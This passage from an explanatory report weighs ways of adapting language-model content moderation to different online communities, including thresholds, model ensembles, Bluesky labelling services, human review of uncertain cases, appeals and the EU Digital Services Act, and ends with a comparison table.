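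A threshold works well when communities differ in how strict they are about the same thing. The bereavement group could remove comments with a rudeness score above 0.4 and the football forum only those above 0.9. A threshold works badly when communities object to different things. If a model rates a joke in r/AskHistorians as no worse than a serious answer, no threshold will remove the joke and keep the answer. Raising the threshold reduces wrong removals overall, but if the model scores harmless comments in a dialect higher than other harmless comments, most of the remaining wrong removals may still affect people who use that dialect.

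### Asking more than one model

If communities could choose between several models, a fault in one would no longer affect every community. They would need test sets to choose well, because a model's reputation or purpose can be misleading. The Bluesky study gave each model Bluesky's policy and tested it on random posts. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect unsafe content, had an F1 score of 0.24, while the general-purpose model it was based on scored 0.44. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were violations, so small differences in score mean little, but the gap in each of these pairs is large.

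A platform might instead have several models vote on each comment. Voting removes mistakes that only a minority of the models make, but it can also reduce enforcement of unusual norms. Suppose each of five models has a 90% chance of recognising a violation of a common norm and a 30% chance for an unusual one. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will catch 99% of the common violations but only 16% of the unusual ones. Real models make similar mistakes, so the gain and the loss would both be smaller.

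Voting among communities has the same weakness. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes Crossmod, a tool that learns from 100 subreddits to detect violations of the norms they share. It can help a new forum with no moderation history catch slurs and personal attacks, but it gives the moderators no information about how their members feel about jokes.

The platform could remove a comment if any of the five models flagged it. That would catch 83% of the unusual violations, but if each model wrongly flagged 5% of harmless comments, the five together would flag 23% of them. Voting is therefore best for rules that should be the same everywhere, such as a ban on threats.

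### Letting users choose the labels

Bluesky separates labelling a post from deciding what to do about it. A labelling service attaches labels such as "rude" or "graphic-media" to posts, and a user's app hides a labelled post, puts a warning over it or shows it as normal, depending on the user's settings. Bluesky runs its own service, but other people can set up theirs, and users choose which to subscribe to. Someone who hates spoilers could subscribe to a service that labels them, and nobody would have to remove the posts for other people.

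How well labels work depends on the effort put into applying them. On Bluesky's own service, software applies six of the nine main labels, and human moderators apply "rude", "threat" and "intolerance". On the random posts, every label the service applied was correct, but it had labelled only 12% of the posts that the researchers judged unsafe. An independent service run by a few volunteers would have trouble covering even that much, unless it kept to one subject or also used a model.

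This arrangement protects differences between people better than differences between communities. A bereavement group needs more than a way for each member to hide cruel replies, because newcomers who haven't changed their settings will still see them, and others may answer them. A subreddit's moderators could subscribe for the whole group, which would let them choose a judge and keep one shared discussion. But if most subreddits picked the same service, they would again share a judge.

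### Sending hard cases to people

Moderators can save time by reviewing only the cases where the model is unsure. In the six large *PluRule* communities, Jev with precedents judged 65% of all comments correctly. Its reported confidence was at least 0.8 for 45% of the comments, and it judged 80% of those correctly. Moderators there would have had to review more than half of the comments and still accept one mistake in five on the rest. Jev did much better when it only had to classify Bluesky posts as safe or unsafe. Its reported confidence was at least 0.8 for 72% of the posts, and it classified 94% of those correctly.

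Alipour and colleagues found that language models did worse on cases that moderators had disputed, which is a good reason to leave those cases to people. They also argue that disagreement helps communities set precedents and reshape their norms. A team that never discussed hard cases would have fewer chances to do either.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, had people review only the comments that copies of a model disagreed on. They chose 171 Korean comments that were hard to judge without knowing Korean culture. GPT-4o searched the web and wrote background notes on each comment, then three copies of it judged whether the comment was offensive. If all three agreed, their verdict stood. Otherwise, three graduate students, two from Indonesia and one from Germany, read a translation and the notes and decided by majority vote.

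The whole system was right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. People had to judge only 28 of the comments, and they judged about 75% of those correctly. The paper gives GPT-4o's accuracy on the same 28 as 67% in one place and 43% in another, but only 67% fits GPT-4o's overall score of 71%. The system got about 11 more comments right than GPT-4o did. If the 67% figure is correct, about nine of those were comments on which the three copies agreed without a person's involvement. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the notes.

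Background knowledge also helped people judge comments. In an earlier trial, participants marked a comment about rooting out "pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive because they didn't know that Koreans widely condemn the people who helped Japan's colonial government. In a test with 12 comments, background notes raised the accuracy of three non-Korean participants from 22% to 61%. A platform could write similar notes about a dialect or a forum's in-jokes, and community members could correct them.

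But the three copies agreed on the wrong answer for 31 of the 143 comments that never reached a person. The three Koreans who originally labelled each comment had been unanimous on 14 of these, so the right answer was probably clear to anyone who knew the culture. In a preliminary comparison, a mix of models from three companies agreed less often than three copies of GPT-4o did, and its unanimous verdicts were no more accurate. A shared model can also misjudge an unusual local norm with high confidence, so moderators should review a small random sample of its high-confidence decisions too.

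Appeals can also catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence, but only wrongful removals that the poster contests. If the platform's staff decide appeals, they may apply the platform's idea of civility, which would make enforcement more alike across communities. If the community's own moderators decide them, a successful appeal can restore the local norm, and the moderators can add the corrected decision to the library of precedents.

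### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users in the EU some rights to reasons and appeals. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes something as illegal or against its terms. The company must identify the law or term it relied on, explain why it applies, disclose whether it used automated means, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. Under Article 20, online platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They must have qualified staff supervise the handling of complaints and may not leave the outcome entirely to software. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body.

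Reasons written for a vast number of decisions may not explain much. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million statements of reasons from eight very large platforms. At that volume, companies have to rely on standard categories and wording. A standard reason such as "You broke the civility rule" doesn't tell someone which words to change.

The Act's requirements are less clear when volunteers moderate. In *Fair Moderation Process*, Husovec (2024) quotes its definition of content moderation, which covers activities, automated or not, "undertaken by providers of intermediary services", and adds that users get procedural rights only for the decisions listed in Article 17. Those rights clearly apply when Reddit removes a post under its site-wide rules, but probably not when a volunteer removes a joke under a subreddit's own rule, because the volunteer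 isn't the provider and the rule isn't one of Reddit's terms.

Automatic removal under a community's rule falls between these cases. The volunteers wrote the rule and switched it on, but Reddit's software judged the comment. Reddit's rules also require users to follow community rules, so a lawyer could argue that breaking one breaks Reddit's terms too. If a court accepted that argument, a shared judge would give members rights they don't have against a volunteer. It would still be unclear under the Act whether the staff who reviewed a complaint had to follow the community's norms.

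By contrast, a volunteer who runs an entire Mastodon server is the provider. The Act covers services normally provided for payment, so it may not cover a server run as a hobby. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules in Article 20 but must still give reasons.

Husovec agrees, to a limited extent, that these rights should be stronger when the decision is more serious. A member who loses the account they use to get support for a rare disease needs a proper hearing. For a deleted jibe about football, a sentence of explanation and a second look by a moderator would usually be enough.

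### How the options compare with adapters

A small forum could start with a high threshold and appeals to its own moderators, then use their decisions as precedents. If it grew large enough, it could train an adapter on those decisions.

| Option | Data needed | Cost | Effect on flattening | Effect on over-flagging | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for each community | Probably thousands of past decisions | Training, repeated when the base model changes | Reduces it where there is enough data | Can increase it, as adapted models flagged more harmless comments | Good for large subreddits, weak for small ones |
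| Precedents | Past cases for each rule, including comments that moderators kept | Longer prompts, and time to correct old decisions | Reduces it where similar cases exist | Depends on whether past decisions were fair | Moderate, with mixed results between models |
| Test set and threshold | Moderators' verdicts on perhaps 100 comments per rule | A few hours, repeated after each update | Preserves differences in strictness, but not unusual kinds of norm | Reduces it overall, but may leave gaps between groups | Clear in theory, little evidence from use |
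| Votes among models | None from the community | Several times the computing | Likely to make it worse for unusual norms | Removes mistakes that the models don't share | Moderate for shared mistakes, weak for local norms |
| Labelling services | Depends on the service | People or models to run each service | Preserves users' choices more than communities' norms | Readers can drop a bad service, but authors can't | Weak |
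| Unsure cases sent to moderators | A usable confidence score | Moderators' time, indefinitely | Reduces it only where the model is unsure | Catches some mistakes, but not confident ones | Moderate, from small or artificial tests |
| Appeals | None | Time for moderators or staff | Reduces it if local moderators decide | Corrects removals that authors challenge | Weak |
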